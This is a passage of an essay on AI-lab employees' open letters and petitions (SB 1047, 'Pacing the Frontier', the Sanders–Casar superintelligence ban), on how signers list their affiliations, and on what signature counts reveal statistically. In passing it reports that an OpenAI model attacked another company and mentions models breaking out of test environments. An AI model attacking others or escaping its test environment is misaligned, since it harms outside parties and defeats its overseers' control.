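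If the United States and China agreed to limit how fast their companies automate AI research, each would want tools to detect cheating by the other. This would be difficult because automated research happens inside data centers, where outsiders see little. The letter does not propose a method. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment on his signature, suggested starting with more openness at home about training and internal use of models, then building the capacity for international agreements that each side can verify. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

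#### Who signed and what the companies said

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It has 1,134 names, 867 of them public and 267 anonymous.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Thezvi reported that the total rose to 1,224 a day later, and Willison recorded 1,324 by early August. Even at Anthropic, only about one in ten employees signed.

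Senior people headed the list, including Dario Amodei, four of his Anthropic co-founders (Olah among them), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help develop the tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published its report. thezvi noted that staff of Musk's xAI were conspicuously missing, although the company's head of legal had signed the SB 1047 statement two years earlier.

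So many executives signed the 2026 document that it is partly a statement by the employers. Olah's company had its own cautious view when he signed in 2024, but in 2026 his chief executive signed too, and the company backed the text within a day. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously, including at least one Anthropic employee. They may have signed before the endorsement, or they may have worried about future employers or public hostility, which their own employer's approval would not prevent.

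#### What the signers wanted

Signers gave different reasons for endorsing the same request. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it "negligent" to have no plan for one. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was "not in favor of stopping". Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought companies and countries must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, who works there on preparing for misaligned models, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

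Signers as far apart as McCoy and Carroll could agree to an option to slow down. A person who expects never to use the option can still want to have it, just as a homeowner who expects no fire may buy an extinguisher. An opponent could object that a government with the power to halt AI research might use it badly or too early. thezvi reports that some critics called even preparatory work a step toward "international tyranny". He dismissed this too quickly, because a treaty that can stop dangerous research needs inspectors and penalties, and it is fair to ask who would control them. But the letter asks only for developing the tools, so those questions would come up before anyone used them.

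Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its first sentence, where the signers write that AI could help create a better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of killing everyone on it, nobody would describe the bridge as a chance of better commutes. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while many signers would take it to mean human extinction.

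thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought that this was deliberate. In his view the letter was as explicit as it could be without losing signatures. Both of them may be right. The vagueness allowed over a thousand people to sign, including executives, and it also means that a legislator cannot tell from the list how many of them fear extinction. The employees who supported SB 1047 had been more concrete about the danger, naming biological weapons and cyberattacks, although those are much smaller disasters than the one Soares had in mind.

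The companies arguably had little to lose by endorsing the letter, since it gives them no new duties and any future limits would also bind their competitors. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, wrote in his comment that he wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. If the letter itself had asked for that, endorsing it would have committed the companies to some work. Still, a company that has publicly agreed that the world may need to slow AI development will find it harder to oppose the next safety law by claiming that the danger is imaginary.

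### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The bill goes much further than SB 1047. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Executives who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

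The ban's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes narrower wording, which requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Under the broader wording, a regulator might argue that some existing models are illegal, since they match people at many tasks.

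*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, describes a statement obtained by the AP in which current employees of AI companies and outside experts backed the bill. The report names two employees but gives no total. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path, adding that he was not speaking for his employer.

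Cerón Uribe and Scholz asked Congress to ban something their industry was openly trying to build. Casar told reporters that the bill would also outlaw "AI building AI", the automation of AI research that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" expected soon. Executives of a company that continued such work after the ban could go to prison. In 2024 the employees who supported SB 1047 had wanted their companies to test models and take reasonable care, which the companies had largely already promised to do.

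By then, the heads of the leading companies had also moved towards supporting a slowdown. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Sanders replied that this was "a start, but it's not enough", as NDTV Profit's *'Hit The Brakes'* (2026) reported. On the day Sanders unveiled the bill, two chief executives told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and wanted global safety rules. These statements fell short of accepting a pause that would last until a federal department existed and had written its rules, which could take years.

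*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if they could not make a model safe. Kokotajlo and Saunders had used the same argument for SB 1047. It was a better argument for that bill, because SB 1047 mostly required what the companies had promised, and none of them had promised never to build superintelligence. The Senate office also claimed that no company had taken meaningful steps to back up its promises. That was too strong, since Altman had said on a podcast in July that OpenAI had at least partly halted its work to deal with the Hugging Face failure.

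Two other bills in the House would require less of the companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, much as SB 1047 would have. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk. Both have Democratic and Republican sponsors, unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, which the Associated Press described as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The employees who spoke to the press for Sanders and Casar backed the proposal least likely to pass. Perhaps they thought that the milder bills would not prevent a catastrophe, or that a demand for a ban would make the milder bills look moderate.

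### How the request changed with the employer's position

| Letter | Employers' position | Request | Employees and former employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to warn, June 2024 | OpenAI promised to keep talking | Companies should let staff criticize them | 13 |
| Kokotajlo and Saunders, August 2024 | OpenAI opposed | Pass SB 1047 | 2 |
| SB 1047 statement, September 2024 | Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favorable | Sign SB 1047 | 113 at publication |
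| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed | Government support for tools to pace AI | 1,134 at publication |
| Statement for the Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Chief executives wanted a slower pace | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | No total reported; 2 named by the press |

When employers disagreed, employees asked for a specific law that would impose duties on their companies and penalties for breaching them. When employers agreed, employees asked the government to develop something and asked nothing of their companies. In July 2026, employees' signatures did not oblige any company to change its behavior, so executives could sign too.

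A letter that has the employer's support may ask for less because its drafters chose a request that executives would accept. thezvi thought that the organizers of "Pacing the Frontier" had made it less explicit to get signatures. By July 2026 the companies also employed many more people than in 2024, AI systems were doing part of their research, and an OpenAI model had just attacked another company. More employees might have signed a strict letter that month than in 2024, but nobody circulated one, so comparing the letters cannot separate the effect of the employers' support from the effect of the news.

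Some signers wanted more than they had asked for. Scholz's name is on the July list that akrolsmir saved, and eight weeks later he was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic also signed in July and resigned on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported. Evan Hubinger, another July signer, stayed at Anthropic and called the risk from present models low, but he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The letter he had signed six weeks earlier contains no probability and does not mention extinction.

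Someone can share the fears Coxon and Hubinger described without supporting the Sanders–Casar bill. A ban might fail if other countries ignored it, for example, or might stop research that would make AI safer. But their statements show that a mild request in a joint letter is a poor guide to how worried its signers are. Employees who wanted to say more than their companies would endorse had to do it in their own words, and most of the 1,134 did not.

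## How signers separate their own views from their institution's

When Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind backed the Sanders–Casar bill, he told the press that he was not speaking for his employer. Employees of companies and universities can separate their own views on a law from their institution's in several ways. They can sign a letter with their name and employer, add a notice that the signature is personal, sign anonymously, leave and speak afterwards, or argue only inside the institution.

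| Option | Main cost to the person | What it protects | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and employer | Possible trouble at work | Very little | What the signer probably knows, and whether they contradict their employer |
| Name with a personal-capacity notice | Much the same | The institution's freedom to disagree | The same, and that the institution has not endorsed the text |
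| Anonymous signature | No chance to explain or answer questions | The signer's job | That one more employee agrees, if the organizers checked |
| Speaking after leaving | Salary and access, sometimes equity | Freedom to speak | Inside knowledge that goes out of date |
| Arguing inside | Time, often without result | Trust of colleagues and managers | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |

### Signing by name

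Neel Nanda, the one current employee who signed the right-to-warn letter by name, wrote in a post at the time that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, his previous employer. He also said he had no specific complaint about how either company treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought that companies building potentially dangerous AI have to earn the public's trust, and that protecting employees who speak up is an early step. Without this explanation, readers might have guessed he had seen something alarming at work.

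Nanda kept his job, and the list of signers of "Pacing the Frontier" that akrolsmir saved two years later gives his title as staff research scientist at Google. This is mild evidence that signing was safe for him and weaker evidence that it was safe for others. The 2024 signers were thinking mainly of OpenAI, and a researcher with Nanda's reputation could have found other work quickly. An engineer whose visa depends on the job would risk more by signing the same letter.

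People who sign by name can also state their own views separately from the letter's text. Seventy of the 1,134 signers in 2026 left a public comment. According to thezvi, Nanda wrote that having the option to change pace was "obviously good" because a change might be needed and would take preparation. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed but warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues, because competition law limits what rival companies may agree to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that signing did not mean agreement.

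### Personal-capacity notices

The academics who signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* state in a footnote that their titles and affiliations are "for identification purposes only" and that no signature represents the views of an institution.

A notice that signers speak only for themselves is easy to add, but how far readers believe it depends on the signer's rank. A doctoral student hardly needs one, because few people would assume that a student speaks for a university. Yoshua Bengio signed as scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The notice matters more for him but is also less convincing, because officials and funders know that he directs the institute's research. A chief executive can hardly use one at all. When Dario Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic cited his signature in its own statement of support.

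Micah Carroll, Erik Jenner and Felix Binder signed the academics' letter supporting SB 1047 as doctoral students at University of California campuses. By July 2026 all three were at companies that had opposed the bill: Carroll at OpenAI, Jenner at Google and Binder at Meta. Companies may have turned away other signers, but these three cases count against the idea that a signature ends a career in the industry.

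### Anonymous signatures

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously. This protected their jobs at a company that had only recently dropped exit terms threatening departing employees' equity, but it also meant that nobody could ask them what they had seen and that they could not reassure readers as Nanda had.

About half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", a February 2026 letter by Google and OpenAI employees, also stayed anonymous, though all were verified as current employees. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight, and the letter asked Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost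 400 of them from Google.

Only 24 percent of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier," the July letter, were anonymous, a smaller share than in the February letter. In February employees asked their companies to defy a government that was threatening a competitor, whereas in July they asked for something that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The difference is consistent with people hiding their names out of fear, although the two letters also drew signers from different mixes of companies.

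An anonymous signature is only as credible as the organizers' checks on who signed. Anonymous signers also have to trust the organizers, who know their names and could lose or leak them.

### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton resigned as a vice-president at Google in the spring of 2023. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied leaving to criticize the company, which he said had acted "very responsibly". He had signed neither of two open letters on AI published shortly before he resigned, because he did not want to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

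Bengio, a close friend, thought that Hinton "could have stayed at Google and spoken out", but that his loyalty prevented it. The Irish Times' *Why 'godfather' of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) adds that Hinton, on principle, never aired corporate grievances in public. He therefore differs from the employees who left OpenAI, whom a contract could silence. Hinton seems to have thought that as long as Google paid him, he would weigh its interests whenever he spoke, even if no one asked him to.

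Resigning can also show how strongly an employee holds a view. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Fortune, 2026). Readers can infer that she cared enough to give up a senior job, which a signature would not have shown.

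Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date and people question their motives. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 experts who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. OpenAI replied that its new structure would resemble that of other labs such as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work" (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The group behind the letter answered that none of its former OpenAI signers worked at Anthropic.

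OpenAI's aside did not answer anything in the letter, but it encouraged readers to dismiss the signers as a competitor's staff. Signers seldom guard against this. The right-to-warn signers who had left OpenAI listed themselves only as "formerly OpenAI", which shows where their knowledge came from but not who employed them when they signed.

### Arguing inside the institution

Most internal arguments leave no public record, so *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by former DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, is unusually useful. It describes a dispute over a Pentagon contract, not a bill, and gives only Turner's side. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he advises readers to discount his descriptions of them accordingly.

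Turner wanted Google to refuse any deal that let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 he made this case on an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organizing through its large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 employees signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner asked signers not to share it outside the company, but the New York Times reported on it.

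Turner drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules and sent them to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, but Turner never received an evaluation. He resigned after news broke in April that Google had signed a contract for "any lawful government purpose".

Arguing inside the company did not get Google to include binding limits on how the military used its models. Public signatures may have had more effect, at least for a time. In March, Dean, Turner and other Google researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that this made some officials more worried that Google might later back out of military work. Google still signed the deal.

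Turner's campaign also shows how little outsiders can conclude from silence. If nobody had leaked the petition and he had kept his job, the public would have known much less about how many of Google's researchers objected.

### Declining to sign

Turner asked several well-known scientists for help, and nearly all declined. Bengio's office told him it would not make a statement and gave no reason. Stuart Russell at first proposed a plan that would have separated his own view from his organization's. Russell chairs the steering committee of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body of researchers founded in 2024. According to Turner, the association would poll its members on whether Anthropic had a right to refuse the Pentagon. If two-thirds agreed, Russell would sign a statement on its behalf. If not, he would sign one personally, and others could join him.

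According to Turner, the association dropped the poll and Russell made no statement. Its interim director gave Turner several reasons, apparently including that Anthropic had already announced its own refusal. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration explains part of the silence. He may be right, but an association whose members joined to discuss research has good reason not to take sides before asking them. That reason does not apply to a personal statement, which needed no poll.

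Some scientists may refuse to sign anything because they advise governments, referee other people's work or teach students who disagree. These refusals rarely become public, because explaining one would mean joining the argument the scientist wanted to avoid. Better-known refusals often have other reasons. Hassabis, for example, did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development because he thought a moratorium would not help if only its signers observed it.

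Events in California suggest that eminent scientists can take a public position without losing much standing as advisers, though junior researchers cannot count on the same treatment. Fei-Fei Li, who opposed SB 1047, helped lead Newsom's expert report on AI policy, and two of the bill's best-known supporters reviewed the report.

Campaigners reply that silence also does harm. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, an essay for people who hesitate to sign, argues that the public needs to hear that many experts think AI could cause human extinction, and that silence works against this. The argument is sound for someone who agrees with the statement but keeps quiet out of caution, but it gives no reason to sign a text one finds too strong or too vague. A scientist with that objection can publish their own assessment.

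### What the law and the rules allow

California law protects some political activity by employees. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to adopt or enforce a policy that keeps employees out of politics or controls their political activities. Section 1102 forbids them to threaten to fire employees to make them take up or drop a political course of action. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read "political activity" broadly enough to include promoting a cause as well as a party or candidate. Signing a letter that asks the governor to sign a bill plausibly qualifies, so OpenAI, Google and Meta probably could not have forbidden their California staff to sign the SB 1047 statement.

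This protection would have had gaps for many signers. Google DeepMind is based in London, where California law does not apply. The right-to-warn letter is less clearly covered than the SB 1047 statement because its signers asked companies, not officials, to act. Neither section lets employees reveal confidential information, which may be why the employees who called safety testing feasible did not name any tests. An employee who loses a job after signing also has to show that politics was the reason, and the company will usually give a different one.

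Companies commonly allow only appointed staff to speak for them. Other employees can sign a letter as individuals without breaking such a rule, as long as they do not claim to represent the company. A note that they signed in a personal capacity is therefore useful evidence that they followed the rule, even if no reader looks at it.

California education law also restricts using the University of California's name to suggest that the university endorses or opposes a political cause. The university's faculty code of conduct makes it misconduct to intentionally present a personal view as the university's position, but it allows professors to list their affiliation in a public statement if it serves only to identify them. The academics' footnote uses nearly the same words. Its drafters had reason to know the rule, because 28 of the 81 signers listed a post or course of study at UC Berkeley.

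The opponents' veto letter, *Open Letter*, has no such notice above or below its list of names. That does not look like a breach, since listing a job title among 228 entries hardly amounts to claiming to speak for a university. William Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came closer to making that claim when he wrote to Newsom that the bill would divert resources from core academic programs at the university's campuses and harm students and faculty. Wang was entitled to this opinion and knew the subject firsthand, but a hurried reader could have mistaken it for a complaint by the university.

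### What the affiliation line leaves out

Berkeley professors are listed first on both the academics' letter for SB 1047 and the letter against it. Anyone who received both could see that the signers' affiliation did not indicate the university's position. The Berkeley name identified the signers as serious scholars and, in California, as local.

Several signers of the academics' letter who worked outside California listed a tie to the state under their current post, such as a doctorate from Berkeley. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University described himself as a former California resident. Having lived in California gives a governor a reason to listen to someone, though it doesn't make that person a better judge of AI. These additions therefore did more than identify the signers, despite the footnote.

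The signers seem to have written most of the lines themselves, so the lists follow no common rule about what to include.

| Signer | Letter | Printed line | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Against SB 1047 | Professor, New York University | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Ion Stoica | Against SB 1047 | Professor, UC Berkeley | Co-founder of Databricks |
| Max Tegmark | For SB 1047 | Professor, MIT; PhD from UC Berkeley | President of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI |
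| Geoffrey Hinton | For SB 1047 | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto; Turing Award winner | Former vice-president at Google |
| Paul Lasserre | Against SB 1047 | Head of AI partnerships, "Large corporation" | The corporation's name |
| Premnath Shenoy | Against SB 1047 | Doctoral student, University of Pittsburgh and AMD | Nothing obvious |

LeCun's case matters most because Meta was lobbying against SB 1047 when he signed. Three other signers listed Meta as their employer, and Shenoy listed both a university and a company, so LeCun could have listed both of his posts. He may have wanted to keep his employer's name out of a personal statement, as many companies would prefer. His job at Meta was also so well known that hardly anyone in the field could have been misled. But the letter was addressed to a governor and read by members of the public, and it presented him only as a distinguished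 academic.

Other signers have been more open about this. Matthew Cartmell of the University of Strathclyde signed the *Leiden Declaration*, whose signers include many mathematicians, and commented that he endorsed it both as an academic and as the chief technology officer of a software company.

Organizers can also influence how signers are listed. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts online as "Roon" appears under that name on the 2026 list. According to thezvi, he said he had given his real name but the organizers thought the pseudonym was cooler. More readers would probably recognize the pseudonym.

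Journalists tend to put the employer first, whatever disclaimer signers print. The Axios headline on the SB 1047 statement began with "Employees at top AI firms", although the signers included former staff. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* covered the right-to-warn letter, but only five of its 13 signers still worked for either company. Goldman's headline put the former OpenAI employees first, though they were fewer than a third of the signers. Editors have good reason to do this, since the employer makes the letter newsworthy, but a disclaimer at the foot of a web page does little to counter such headlines.

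### Whether to print the institution's name

A signer who prints an institution's name uses a reputation that other people built. When 19 employees of Google DeepMind backed SB 1047, their signatures carried weight partly because of the work of colleagues who had no say and may have thought the bill foolish. A public university also belongs to its students and to taxpayers, who disagree about politics. On this view, signers who leave the name out are being considerate, and LeCun was right to leave Meta out of his signature line.

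However, readers can also use the institution's name to judge what a signer is likely to know and stands to gain. The lab employees' claim that companies could test for severe risks was worth reading because they worked at companies that ran such tests. LeCun's employer would have had to comply with the bill. Scientific journals ask authors to declare paid positions so that readers can judge the argument with those interests in mind.

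Signers can disclose where they work without speaking for their institution, which resolves most of the conflict over listing affiliations. The objection to borrowing an institution's reputation is that signers seem to speak for it. A notice that the views are personal reduces this problem and still lets readers see the signer's job, which they need to judge the signer's knowledge and interests. Headlines often ignore these notices, so signers still borrow some of the institution's reputation, but this is less harmful than letting a company's senior scientist appear as a disinterested professor.

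Signers have less reason to name an employer that has little to do with the subject. Brian Holtz signed the veto letter as a software engineer at Walmart. The company's name adds little to his authority on AI, and it might lead someone to think that Walmart opposed the bill.

Requiring signers to disclose every interest would make the list unreadable, because almost every computer scientist has some grant, share or former employer in the industry. Some employees would also sign anonymously rather than name a company that disliked the letter, and readers would then know less. Lasserre's "Large corporation" is a sensible compromise for someone in that position, because it reveals the kind of interest he has without naming his employer.

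A workable rule would have signers list their paid posts, the companies they founded and the advocacy groups they lead, if the proposed law would affect those organizations or the organizations campaign on it. Under that rule, LeCun's line would have included Meta, Stoica's Databricks and Tegmark's the Future of Life Institute. A note under each list of signers would have stated that none of these organizations had signed.

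## What a list of signatures shows about expert opinion

The job titles on a letter help a reader guess what each signer knows, but the list doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. Fifteen current OpenAI employees signed the statement supporting SB 1047 in September 2024. That number is consistent with either nearly half the staff wanting the bill or fewer than one in twenty.

### Signers, supporters and staff

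If only people who agree with a letter sign it, three quantities are related in a simple way:

signers ÷ staff = share of staff who agree × chance that a person who agrees signs

Rough estimates from 2024 put OpenAI's staff at just over 1,700, so its 15 signers were about 0.9 percent of the company. If one supporter in fifty signed, 44 percent of the staff supported the bill. If one in five signed, only 4.4 percent did. An outsider cannot tell from the list alone what share of supporters signed, so the list sets a minimum of about 0.9 percent on staff support but no maximum.

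Besides having the courage to sign, a supporter has to hear about the letter in time, find its wording acceptable and be willing to join a public campaign. If the organizers' message had reached only 170 of OpenAI's 1,700 employees, the 15 signers would have been 9 percent of those who had the chance to sign. A short list can therefore mean that the organizers knew few people at the company.

The headcount is also uncertain, but this matters less. If OpenAI had employed 3,000 people, the signers would have been 0.5 percent of them, and the two estimates of support would have been 25 and 2.5 percent. The higher estimate would still be ten times the lower, because the gap comes from not knowing what share of supporters signed.

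Deciding whom to count in the denominator is harder. OpenAI's 1,700 included lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. The same estimates gave Google DeepMind about 2,600 employees and Meta's AI research group about 1,200, though the Meta figure is less certain. The 22 signers from these two groups were about 0.6 percent of their combined staff. Someone who wanted the number to look small could divide by all of the roughly 250,000 people at Google and Meta and get less than 0.01 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the smaller denominator is better for a letter about testing advanced models, because Google's advertising salespeople have no more expertise in that than salespeople elsewhere.

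The share of employees who signed can't be calculated from the later total of more than 125 signers, because that total includes both current and former employees. Nobody has counted everyone who ever left the five companies, and people who moved from one lab to another would be counted at both. Dividing 125 by the roughly 6,000 people then working on AI at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic gives 2 percent, but this overstates the share of current staff who signed, since many of the 125 had left. The clearest figure covers only current employees at the three companies that opposed the bill. The San Francisco Standard, as quoted by Tech.co, counted 37 signers among them, which is 0.7 percent of about 5,500.

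### The same calculation for 2026

Better company headcounts are available for "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development. On the evening the letter appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask searched its web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees LinkedIn listed. The table shows his figures, as reproduced by thezvi, beside the rough ones for 2024.

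| Company | SB 1047 statement, 2024 | Share | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 of 1,700 | 0.9% | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 19 of 2,600 | 0.7% | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta's AI research group | 3 of 1,200 | 0.3% | No staff figure | – |
| Anthropic | No count of current staff | – | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% |

These figures are also approximate. LinkedIn misses people without profiles and counts some who have left without updating theirs, and a text search may pick up a company's name in a signer's comment. Trask's Google figure may include staff outside DeepMind. Still, only very large errors would change the conclusion that a small share of the staff at the three companies signed, about 4 percent.

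OpenAI had about 23 times as many signers in 2026 as in 2024 but only about four times the share of staff, because the company had grown so much. The fourfold rise could come from wider agreement, greater willingness to sign, or both. By the relation above, if only one supporter in fifty had signed in 2026, as in the more generous reading of the 2024 figure, 167 percent of OpenAI's staff would have had to agree. So at least one supporter in thirty must have signed. By the same reasoning, at least one supporter in ten signed at Anthropic, and if one in five did, about half the company agreed with the text.

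Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" on the letter's main point. He was reasonably struck that people at rival companies had signed the same text. But agreement among signers at four companies is not consensus within any of them. Going by the figures alone, 90 percent of Anthropic's staff and more than 95 percent of OpenAI's could have disagreed or had no opinion.

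The relation also applies to two rival lists. In 2024, 37 current employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement supporting SB 1047, while five entries on the letter asking for a veto listed OpenAI, Google or Meta as the employer. If supporters and opponents were equally likely to sign, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than seven to one. If supporters were seven times as likely to sign, the two groups were about the same size. That is plausible, because the companies were already arguing against the bill, which gave opponents less reason to sign.

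The gap between signers for and against the bill varies more by company than the totals suggest. OpenAI had 15 signers for the bill and one against. Three Meta employees signed for it and three against, or four against counting Yann LeCun, who didn't list Meta in his affiliation. Meta's numbers are too small to support any conclusion about its staff, but they don't fit the picture of lab researchers united against their managers.

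### How far a letter should change a reader's mind

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither hypothesis, even if it looks impressive.

Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that most staff at the AI companies support a bill and that only 10 percent do. Then a letter appears with 100 names. If there are 6,000 staff, 10 percent support means 600 supporters, and organizers have to persuade one in six of them. Perhaps there is a 60 percent chance that they manage it. Under majority support they need only one supporter in thirty, and the chance might be 90 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the legislator's probability of majority support should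 rise from 50 percent to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

The legislator learns little from the letter because a determined minority could also have produced it. On the same assumptions, the legislator would have learned more if no letter had appeared. Organizers have a 10 percent chance of failing to collect 100 names under majority support and a 40 percent chance under 10 percent support, so without a letter the probability of majority support should fall from 50 to 20 percent.

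The absence of a public letter from a company's staff is evidence about their views only if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees risked losing their equity if they criticized the company. If they were very unlikely to publish a letter whatever they thought, the lack of one was little evidence of their views. This is one reason the employees' request for a right to warn mattered to outsiders.

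A letter is strong evidence about how many people hold a view when it has more names than the smaller camp could supply. If 2,000 of the 6,000 had signed, 10 percent support would have been nearly ruled out, since only 600 people would have held the view. None of the letters by lab employees came close to that. Even the 9.8 percent who signed at Anthropic rule out only levels of support below 9.8 percent, and only if nobody signed a text they disagreed with.

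People sometimes sign letters they don't agree with. If 10 percent of a company's staff agree with a letter and half of them sign, while 5 percent of the rest sign because a colleague asked or the chief executive had signed, then 9.5 percent of the staff will have signed. Nearly half of those signatures would come from people who did not agree. Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic, but its signing rate alone would be much the same if it had.

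### Costly signatures

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a person's view because people who do not hold that view would lose too much by doing it. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose equity worth nearly $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Suppose one in ten people who sincerely thought the company reckless would have refused to sign, but only one in a thousand people who did not think so. The likelihood ratio is then 100, so an observer who initially saw a 5 percent chance that he was sincere should raise that to about 84 percent.

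Employees of OpenAI or Anthropic risked less by signing "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman told reporters the day after the petition was published that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Anthropic, in a post quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, tied the petition's request to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. An employee who signed was therefore repeating the company's position. Suppose 20 percent of employees who feared that AI research would outrun human control signed, and 5 percent of those who did not fear this. Signing would then be four times as likely among those with the fear, and a signature should raise an observer's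 estimate that an employee had it from 5 percent to about 17 percent.

These probabilities are invented, but other plausible numbers would probably give the same ordering. Google had not endorsed the letter when it appeared, so the 199 signers from Google probably took a little more risk. Many of the founders who asked Newsom for a veto believed that SB 1047 would hurt their businesses, so they risked almost nothing by signing. They may have been sincere, but their signatures are poor evidence of it, because a founder who thought the bill harmless to the public but bad for the firm would have signed as well.

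The more people stand to lose by signing a letter, the fewer of its supporters sign it. A risky letter is therefore better evidence that its signers mean what they say, but worse evidence of how many others agree. Thirteen people signed the right-to-warn letter of June 2024, and the July 2026 letter had 1,134 names when it came out, but this doesn't mean that nearly ninety times as many employees were worried in 2026.

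Kokotajlo's refusal is excellent evidence that he distrusted OpenAI, but his sacrifice doesn't show that the company deserved his distrust. That depends on what OpenAI did, and a sincere person with partial information can be wrong about it.

### Who is really on the list

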